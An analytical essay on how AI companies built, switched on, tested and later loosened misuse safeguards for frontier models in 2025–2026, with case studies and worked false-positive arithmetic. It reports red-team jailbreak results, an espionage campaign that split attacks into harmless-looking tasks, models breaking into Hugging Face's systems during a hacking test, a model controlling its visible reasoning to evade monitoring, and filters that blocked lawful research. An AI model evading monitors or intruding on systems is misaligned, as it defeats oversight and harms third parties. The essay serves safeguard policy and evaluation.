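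Anthropic switched the protections on with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 87 days after releasing Sonnet 3.7. The most important were new classifiers, which at first blocked only material related to biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic described which uses it prohibited, which were sensitive but sometimes acceptable, and which were clearly harmless, then had a model generate examples of each.

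Anthropic also focused the safeguards on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on one request after another, rather than trying to stop every jailbreak. Experts had told it that making such a weapon involves many difficult steps over a long time, so a wrongdoer would need help repeatedly. Anthropic accepted that users might still extract a single fact that they could look up anyway, and it planned to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding a new jailbreak.

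Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The weights are so large that stealing them at a limited speed would take a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

The evidence that Opus 4 needed these protections was suggestive. It did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time, improved more modestly and didn't come near the threshold. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model had not.

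Anthropic built the protections because it expected future models to be more capable, but it switched them on because it was unsure what its current model could do. This is close to a policy of preparing safeguards in advance and activating them when a model's capabilities are uncertain.

Later evidence never settled whether Opus 4 itself needed the protections. Anthropic's laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and newer models made the question moot. By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow range of biological requests was enough, because it had become concerned about well-resourced wrongdoers and its models could do more real scientific work. In hindsight, starting early looks like a good decision. The protections affected few requests and added only moderately to computing costs, and a company that had waited for proof about Opus 4 would still have been waiting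 when much stronger models arrived.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI followed a similar sequence that summer. On 18 June, it warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology. It had already put early versions of its new safeguards on o3, a model below that level, which helped it improve its detection systems and fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious conversations.

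On 17 July, 29 days after the warning, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, and treated it as High. Work on the safeguards had begun long before the warning. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), they drew on more than a year of effort.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed instructions on biology that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checked every conversation for biology content, catching 96% of it in tests, and passed what it found to a slower model that judged whether the material was dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower model caught 84% of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also banned users who tried to get help with a biological threat, and in extreme cases it might report them to the police.

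OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent answered four of ten very hard questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that required searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. But it did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven experts thought it could considerably help graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes in its advice that could set a fairly experienced person back by months.

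OpenAI's previous models were already on the verge of High, and each new one had improved a little. A company that considers only whether the latest improvement is large can cross a threshold through small steps without noticing. OpenAI therefore based its decision on the improvements taken together.

OpenAI also tested whether the agent helped people without a background in biology. Contractors answered questions about producing two dangerous biological agents, with and without the tool. The average score on one quiz was 50.5% with the tool and 44.7% without it, and on the other it was 36.9% with the tool and 37.8% without it.

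These results don't show that the safeguards were unnecessary, because the participants used a near-final version of the product, apparently with at least some of its safeguards on. A weak model could produce the same scores as a capable model with good safeguards. OpenAI had also designed the study to detect only a large effect. To learn whether the safeguards were needed, it would have had to give similar people a version without them, under close supervision.

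OpenAI continued to treat its later models as High in biology, but their results were still mixed in February 2026. None of the models it compared that month matched the median expert at correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, although all of them beat the median expert at troubleshooting virology. As with Opus 4, the evidence justified caution but was too weak to show that the danger was real.

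### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was preparing for expected capability in cybersecurity by planning as though each new model could reach High. On 5 February 2026, it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High.

By then the reason had changed, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not rule out that the model was at High, because it was the first to pass all three tests OpenAI used as warning signs. It solved 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary for High but not sufficient, since the simulated networks have no active defenders. The model also failed every challenge in a harder set, built by Irregular, that required it to plan an attack in several stages.

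The safeguards used the same design as OpenAI's earlier ones for biology, with a fast classifier followed by a slower model. OpenAI could also send risky requests to a less capable model, and it required people who often used the riskiest functions to prove their identity.

These safeguards were fairly weak. Hired attackers spent 3,526 hours attacking the slower monitoring model while it guarded the earlier GPT-5.2 models. They found six jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests and 14 that worked on most of them. They confirmed 132 cases of prohibited material that the monitor had missed. The AI Security Institute then needed only about ten hours to write a single message that defeated the monitor. With up to 200 tries per request, it got prohibited help on 78% of the test requests.

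OpenAI released the model anyway and promised to fix the gaps. It argued that jailbreaks were hard to find and that its account checks could still catch someone who used one. That may have been reasonable for a model that perhaps wasn't at High, but it shows that building a safeguard in advance doesn't make it strong. The main benefit of building early came later, through practice. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, for example by adding probes. It gained this practice shortly before it was needed, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were completing a simulated corporate attack from start to finish within a few months of GPT-5.3-Codex.

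### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic had little doubt that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous, but it had no safeguards strong enough for it. It decided against a general release because the model's abilities had increased so much. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the 7 April announcement on his blog, thought the risks were credible and that extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

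Anthropic also announced a plan to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model, improve them, and eventually release models as capable as Mythos to everyone else. The following week, it released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Security professionals who needed to make such requests could apply for an exemption. Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's cyber skills during training.

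Anthropic carried out the plan quickly, but its statements along the way are hard to reconcile. When it released Opus 4.8 on 28 May (Axios, *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8*, 2026), it expected to bring Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the robust safeguards this would require. Seven days later, it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to the public, 63 days after announcing that it was withholding Mythos Preview.

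Anthropic more likely gave up some precision than invented the missing safeguards in a week. The 2 June statement described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but broad, and Anthropic said it had set them cautiously to release the model quickly. The safeguards sent most requests about biology and chemistry, as well as risky cybersecurity requests, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that the company expected harmless requests to go to the weaker model less often as testing continued.

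The tests before launch were encouraging. Outside attackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first attempt. An outside partner tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept the model from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test, so the result is weak evidence of how they would hold up against a determined attacker.

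Withholding Mythos Preview had a clear benefit, because the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the meantime. But the model was useful for much more than hacking, and ordinary customers had to wait two months for abilities that carried no particular risk. Anthropic could have shortened the wait by building the broad fallback before it finished the model, because handing a request to an older model doesn't require knowing exactly what the new one can do.

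### Astra

OpenAI's Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, is the only one of these models whose developer first suspected a dangerous capability and then found it before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began automatically monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training.

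OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. By then, experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions at first.

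On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new training cut the share of attacks that succeeded by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

The comparison with earlier GPT models probably makes Astra look better than it should. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that other AI models wrote the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models were therefore bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

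An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and Astra will often refuse a request again after refusing it once. Still, 91.5% would be a poor result if refusals were the only safeguard. The tests measured the model alone, without the classifiers and account checks that an attacker would also have to get past.

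When Astra turned out to be at Critical, OpenAI relied partly on stricter isolation and monitoring that it had introduced after an accident. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. Astra wasn't one of those models, and no criminal was involved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later and then paused the training of new models for two weeks.

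### How much warning the companies had

| Model | Counted from | Safeguards in use | Days | What the company knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Release of Sonnet 3.7, 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | Prepared for future capability, then unsure of present capability |
| ChatGPT agent | Public warning, 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 29 | Prepared for future capability, then unsure of present capability |
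| GPT-5.3-Codex | Planning statement, 10 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 57 | Prepared for future capability, then unsure of present capability |
| Claude Fable 5 | Decision to withhold Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 | Confident of present capability, but without adequate safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical not ruled out, 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 27 | Unsure of present capability for 25 days, then confident |

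These periods are much shorter than the time it takes to build the safeguards. The biology safeguards on ChatGPT agent took over a year, and Astra's cyber safeguards developed from those on GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released 210 days earlier. OpenAI was ready within a month in the last row because most of the system already existed. A company without such a system might need longer to prepare for a dangerous model.

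In each of the first three rows, the company acted on doubt about a finished model, when it had no time left to build safeguards. Doubt worked as a trigger because the company had already started building them in response to an earlier forecast. A company with no forecast could use the same trigger and find, as Anthropic did in April 2026, that it had no adequate safeguards to switch on.

### Did the companies loosen their standards first?

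Critics accuse companies of weakening their rules just before the rules apply. The clearest case is from 14 May 2025, when Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must protect against, eight days before it first applied the standard.

Anthropic's reason was that jailbreaks were a more likely route to widespread misuse than theft, which fits its view of how someone would make a weapon. The change didn't affect the classifiers or other protections against misuse by customers. Anthropic was also about to apply ASL-3 to a model that it could have argued didn't need it, which a company that only wanted to avoid its own rules wouldn't do.

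The timing still counts against it. Anthropic had been preparing these protections for weeks, so it must have known how well they would meet the old standard. In its 22 May announcement, Anthropic listed defences against more sophisticated insiders among the things it still had to improve. It probably narrowed the standard at least partly because it couldn't yet meet the wider one. A stolen copy of the weights would have none of the classifiers, so narrowing the standard was a real reduction in the protection Anthropic had promised. It could have kept the old standard, applied the new protections anyway, and admitted which requirement it had not met.

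On the day of the launch, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made the related complaint that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, in advance. The main list of changes on the company's website didn't clearly mention this. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had reorganised the levels and that the policy still described the abilities that would call for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered tests to warn that a model was getting close to ASL-4, and those were missing from the policy.

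When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model treated as High in cybersecurity, it also said that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It had meant to require special safeguards for use inside the company only for High models that could also work independently for long periods, but the wording could be read as requiring them for any High model. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for that ability, and that its internal monitoring would not have been adequate under the stricter reading.

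OpenAI may well have meant this all along. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face during internal testing a few months later. Stricter internal safeguards from February might have prevented the break-in. So the critics are right about the timing and partly right about the effect, though neither case proves that OpenAI acted in bad faith.

### Trying safeguards on a weaker model

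Anthropic and OpenAI both tested new safeguards on models that didn't need them. Anthropic ran its biology classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 while outside researchers attacked them, and OpenAI put its biology safeguards on o3 and its cyber monitor on the GPT-5.2 models. Anthropic also used Opus 4.7 to test safeguards publicly with ordinary customers.

Such a trial is a good way to find faults in the safeguards themselves. A classifier that misses a disguised request will probably miss it whichever model it protects. The AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards on o3, and over four rounds it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI fixed all seven. A public trial also reveals problems that a small group of attackers wouldn't cause, such as more alerts about harmless requests than staff can review in time.

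A trial of safeguards on a weak model reveals much less about the danger. When someone gets past the safeguards, the model's answer may be too poor to help them, so the trial can't show how much harm the same jailbreak would do on a strong model. A weak model also attracts fewer serious criminals. If Opus 4.7 was of little use for breaking into companies, people who wanted to do that had little reason to spend weeks attacking its safeguards. A trial that turns up no serious misuse could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody dangerous had tried them.

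A stronger model can also make new attacks possible. It might understand an encoded request that would confuse a weaker model, or put together an attack from pieces that each look harmless. A classifier used only on a chatbot would also never have checked the web pages and programs that ChatGPT agent could use.

Some safeguards rely on a weakness that later models don't have. FAR.AI, a research group that tested ChatGPT agent, warned that the agent's protections depended heavily on reading the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this written reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI could not have found this by testing an older model instead of Astra.

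A trial also can't show that a company is guarding against too few dangers. Anthropic tested new cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7, but Fable 5 also needed much broader ones for biology. Anthropic learned this partly from an experiment with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. It asked the model to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Without special training, the model did better than software built for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

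A trial also applies safeguards early to people who use the weaker model. Security researchers who wanted Opus 4.7 to look for software flaws had to apply for an exemption, even though Anthropic had tried to make the model worse at that work. This can be reasonable if the trial is short and the company uses what it learns. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 doesn't include what the Opus 4.7 trial found, so outsiders can't judge whether the trial was worthwhile.

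Gaps left by testing safeguards on a weaker model are easier to close if a few people get the stronger model first. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for two months, and OpenAI gave a small group Astra's most advanced functions before expanding access. These users are mostly honest, so their work reveals little about criminals, but it shows what the model can do. Hired attackers can then try to get the same results from the version with safeguards. OpenAI did a little of this for GPT-5.3-Codex by choosing test requests that the new model would have answered dangerously without its safety training. However, its hired attackers were still working on older models.

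## Adjusting safeguards after launch

Testing before launch leaves gaps, and a deployer learns much more once the public starts using a model. It may find misuse that calls for tighter safeguards, or find that its filters keep blocking harmless work. Tightening is usually urgent because someone may be about to get hurt, but a deployer can easily put off loosening because it rarely has a deadline.

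### From a suspicious pattern to a patch

To notice misuse, a deployer needs records of how people used the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all requests and answers on models of that strength for 30 days, including those from business customers. An attacker who spreads a task over a hundred requests is much harder to spot if the deployer deletes each request immediately. The records also help staff find harmless requests that the filters blocked.

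Staff then have to confirm that a suspicious pattern is misuse. For example, requests to probe a company's network may come from an intruder or from someone the company hired to test its defences. Staff can check what else the account has done and whether other accounts are doing the same. They can ban an account quickly, but anyone else who knows how to get around the safeguard can still do so, so the deployer also has to fix it.

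Anthropic said in 2025 that after finding a jailbreak, it would generate similar artificial ones and train a new classifier on them. The deployer then has to test the repair. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds, in case a change has reopened an old gap. A good retest also includes harmless requests, because the fastest way to stop an attack is to block everything that resembles it, which can block harmless requests too. If the repair will take too long, the deployer can switch off a feature, send risky requests to a weaker model, or withdraw the service.

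A spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 gives some idea of how long it can take to respond to misuse. In mid-September, the company noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. It believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The attackers broke into a few of their targets. They had divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and told the model they worked for a security company. A launch test that checks only whether a model refuses openly harmful requests would not have revealed this weakness.

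A more lasting fix took months. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. Opus 4.7 had them in April, about seven months after the company noticed the campaign.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch because the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. The controls barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

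| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic mentions no criminal use of the method in its account.

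Anthropic argued that the method gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion while its best product was off the market, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, which makes it more credible. Anthropic also reported that government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

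Anthropic trained a new classifier before the model returned. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique that led to the export controls in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks, set up a team to watch for their reports around the clock, and promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards.

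Users had no access to Fable 5 for about 19 days. When it came back, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. Programmers were therefore inconvenienced by a fix for a weakness that Anthropic itself described as minor.

The 19 days include two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, so they are a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can patch a classifier. The withdrawal lasted that long mainly because Anthropic couldn't restrict some users without cutting off all of them, and because nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious the weakness was. A deployer could prepare for the first problem by building identity checks before it needs them.

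### Rating a weakness

After the withdrawal, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort a working attack still requires, and how easily other people could learn the technique. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Staff can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

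If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, its rating is zero whatever the other answers are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

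If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably also have received a zero rating, so an agreed scale might have prevented the withdrawal. But a developer has a reason to want low ratings, and it can lower a rating by counting more tools as "existing".

### What "under 5% of sessions" means

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure doesn't measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the safeguards blocked. It includes correct blocks, and it counts a session with one block in fifty requests the same as a session in which they blocked every request.

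An average block rate also doesn't show which users are blocked most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hold 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and the safeguards block one request in each of 45 sessions. That is 4.5% of sessions but only about 0.2% of requests. If biologists held 30 of those sessions and were blocked in 27, then 90% of their sessions were affected, compared with about 2% of everyone else's. When a biologist gives up and switches to another company's model, their sessions are no longer counted, so the average block rate falls.

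Benchmark results suggest the burden was this uneven. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. If blocked questions earned no marks, the safeguards blocked about four in ten of the questions the model would have answered correctly.

The drop was much smaller where a weaker model took over. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The overall score was 22.0%. If that score is a simple average across tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, roughly three times the share that Anthropic reported for sessions.

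Companies also choose what to call a false positive. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as breaking into a system to test it, which they also block on purpose.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. They allow many of these but still block a large fraction as a precaution.
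- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, which they should allow.

A security tester hired to break into a client's network belongs in the second group. Anthropic intends the classifier to stop her, so it wouldn't count the block as an error, even though she loses a day's work. A company can therefore report few false positives while blocking a lot of lawful work.

### Why most people flagged are innocent

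Because misuse is rare, most of the users a classifier flags are innocent, just as most of the requests it blocks are harmless. Suppose a service has a million monthly users, 50 of whom are trying to misuse it, and its classifier flags 99% of the misusers and 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag about 50 misusers and 5,000 innocent people, so about 1% of the people it flags are misusers.

In general, let *m* be the share of users who are misusers, *s* the share of misusers that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of innocent users that it flags. The share of flagged users who are misusers is then

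*sm* / (*sm* + *f*(1 − *m*))

With *m* at one in 20,000, raising *s* from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference. Reducing *f* helps much more.

A common way to flag fewer innocent people is to check twice, as OpenAI does with its fast classifier and slower model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's September successor, describes a similar system for cyber requests. In the example, suppose a second check confirms 95% of the flagged misusers and clears 98% of the flagged innocent people. About 47 misusers and 100 innocent people would remain flagged, so nearly a third of those flagged would be misusers. This works only if the second check detects something the first one missed. If the same alarming words trigger both, the second will repeat most of the first one's mistakes.

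The numbers also affect what a deployer can reasonably do to people it flags. It would be unfair to ban 5,000 innocent users to catch 50 others, but sending their requests to a weaker model does them much less harm. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This means fewer refusals for everyone else, but someone flagged by mistake may have trouble with many later requests.

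### What the filters cost

Precise classifiers are possible when the forbidden topic is narrow. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its first classifiers for weapons-related requests increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. By January 2026, it had a version that refused 0.05% of real traffic. This version screened traffic first with probes that need little computing, so it used about a fortieth as much computing as a design in which one large classifier read everything.

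Even a low rate of blocked requests can add up for heavy users. If blocks fell at random on 0.05% of requests, someone who made 1,000 requests a month would have a 39% chance of being blocked at least once. In practice, blocks are concentrated among people who work near the forbidden topic.

Fable 5 blocked far more than this because its filters covered whole fields at launch, including almost all of biology.

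Users soon complained about the filters. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a French news article, describes security researchers whose requests for simple code analysis triggered them. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash over diverted questions on biological and chemical research, even though Anthropic promoted the product as a tool for discovering drugs. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also describes the filters as quite sensitive, but says Anthropic was entitled to use them and was acting consistently with its views. People who post about blocked requests are not a representative sample, so these reports can't establish how often the filters blocked requests.

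Before launching Astra, OpenAI warned users that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended. They might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, a user might be able to review a paused action and continue, but in software that used Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task would stop. That could be expensive for a company whose software runs unattended overnight.

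Some of this friction came from checks on the model's own unauthorised actions, which are separate from the checks on human misuse. OpenAI runs them whenever Astra uses tools and says they require significant computing power. It also reported that Astra refused harmless requests less often than its predecessor in a test of difficult cases. The test measured the model's own refusals, so it doesn't show how often the separate monitors interrupt people. Axios noted that limiting Astra would also stop some businesses and public agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

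### Access for verified professionals

A deployer can keep strict filters for the public and relax them for people who verify their identity and their need for wider access. Anthropic runs two such schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, so that a security team can apply for the one that suits its work. In return, members accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Exemptions can also be limited to one field, and under Anthropic's plan, biologists would work without the biology filters but keep the cyber ones.

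Verification also makes the public filter more accurate. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 innocent people flagged in the earlier example were security professionals. Once they have their own access, the filter flags 1,000 innocent people and 50 misusers, so misusers rise from 1% to nearly 5% of those flagged. Reviewers then have far fewer cases and can spend longer on each.

The access schemes took longer than biologists and security workers had reason to hope. On 9 June, Anthropic wrote that some biomedical researchers would get access in the coming weeks, but an executive told Axios that the company had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to vetted users more widely. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its most capable model still blocked life-science research, and called an access programme one of its highest priorities. It announced the programme's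 first participants on 1 September, 84 days after the launch.

Security teams outside Anthropic's partner programme waited longer still. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the verification scheme at first covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. It began covering a Mythos model on 6 October, 119 days after Fable 5 came out. By November, Anthropic was inviting organisations in both fields to apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

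Some people were excluded whatever their qualifications. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, though Anthropic was negotiating wider access with the government. SecurityWeek reported that the partner programme was focused on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. Freelance researchers and small university laboratories may do equally useful work, but a large hospital chain can meet such requirements much more easily.

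Developers can help people outside the schemes by offering a finished product that does a single job. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification scheme. The product scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. Customers get much of the defensive benefit without open-ended use of the model.

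Verified access also gives thieves a reason to take over members' accounts, which come with fewer filters. Close monitoring is the main protection against this, but Anthropic has made an exception. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible members of the cyber scheme whose data the company already does not retain can keep that arrangement until a new monitoring system is ready. Anthropic may therefore have the fewest records on some of the users it filters least.

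### Have companies loosened their safeguards?

Anthropic has loosened Fable's safeguards several times, and quite quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| By 11 June | Anthropic reverses a hidden limit on AI development work | The limit was expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic |
| 1 July | A new cyber classifier comes with Fable 5's return | More blocks on harmless coding requests |
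| 7 August | A narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |
| 9 November | More precise filters on Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The hidden limit made Fable 5 worse at helping people develop advanced language models, and those users got no notice. Willison (2026) thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company undid the limit within 48 hours. A silent safeguard is unfair to users. It is also hard to correct, because people can't report a mistake they don't know about.

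The August change is the best documented. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the classifier's rules for what to block to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. After the change, Fable 5 could explain laboratory results to a patient or help a doctor with clinical work, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic argued that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

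In August, the 85% figure referred to all biology requests that Fable 5 diverted in Anthropic's tests, but in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. A patient asking such questions would notice a great improvement, but someone designing a drug might notice almost none.

The September figure also combines two changes. Anthropic made its cyber classifiers more accurate, and it decided to let Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, a category of work that had previously been blocked. If all the reported reductions can be multiplied together, cyber blocks in November were about 16% of their summer level, and biology blocks were about 9% of their launch level. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different models and products.

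It is harder to tell whether the looser safeguards are as strong. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of the new scale, so the Fable 5.1 statement could be true even if testers had found a serious jailbreak one level down.

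Commercial pressure probably helped. Fable 5's filters annoyed paying customers, and Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 partly as a response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. In the same release, it let eligible customers use the model without the 30-day records, before the replacement system was ready. Anthropic loosened that safeguard because customers wanted it, and gave no evidence that the danger had fallen.

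In each case, Anthropic loosened the filters because it had become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or because it had changed its mind about where to draw the line, not because it had found the model less dangerous than it had feared. OpenAI came closer to dropping a precaution because the danger had not appeared. In 2019, it released the full GPT-2 after nine months without strong evidence of misuse.

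Anthropic's weapons protections are still in place, although tests never settled whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. A safeguard that stays until someone proves it unnecessary will usually become permanent, because it is hard to prove that a capable model is harmless. That may well be the right outcome for mass-casualty weapons, but it is harder to defend for a filter that stops thousands of programmers from debugging their code.

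### A date and a test for loosening

Anthropic and OpenAI both have people available around the clock to respond to newly found jailbreaks. A blocked harmless request is rarely an emergency, so loosening safeguards depends much more on someone scheduling the work. Anthropic promised at launch to narrow Fable 5's filters as soon as possible, and OpenAI planned to keep adjusting Astra's, but neither company gave a date.

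When a deployer switches on a safeguard, it could set a date for reviewing it. For a filter added in a hurry, such as Fable 5's new classifier in July, 30 days would be reasonable. The deployer would then restore the previous filter unless staff showed that the new one was stopping attacks the old one missed. Safeguards against weapons should stay on during the review, and the deployer should publish its reason for keeping or changing them. Each review should also remeasure how much the model adds to other available tools.

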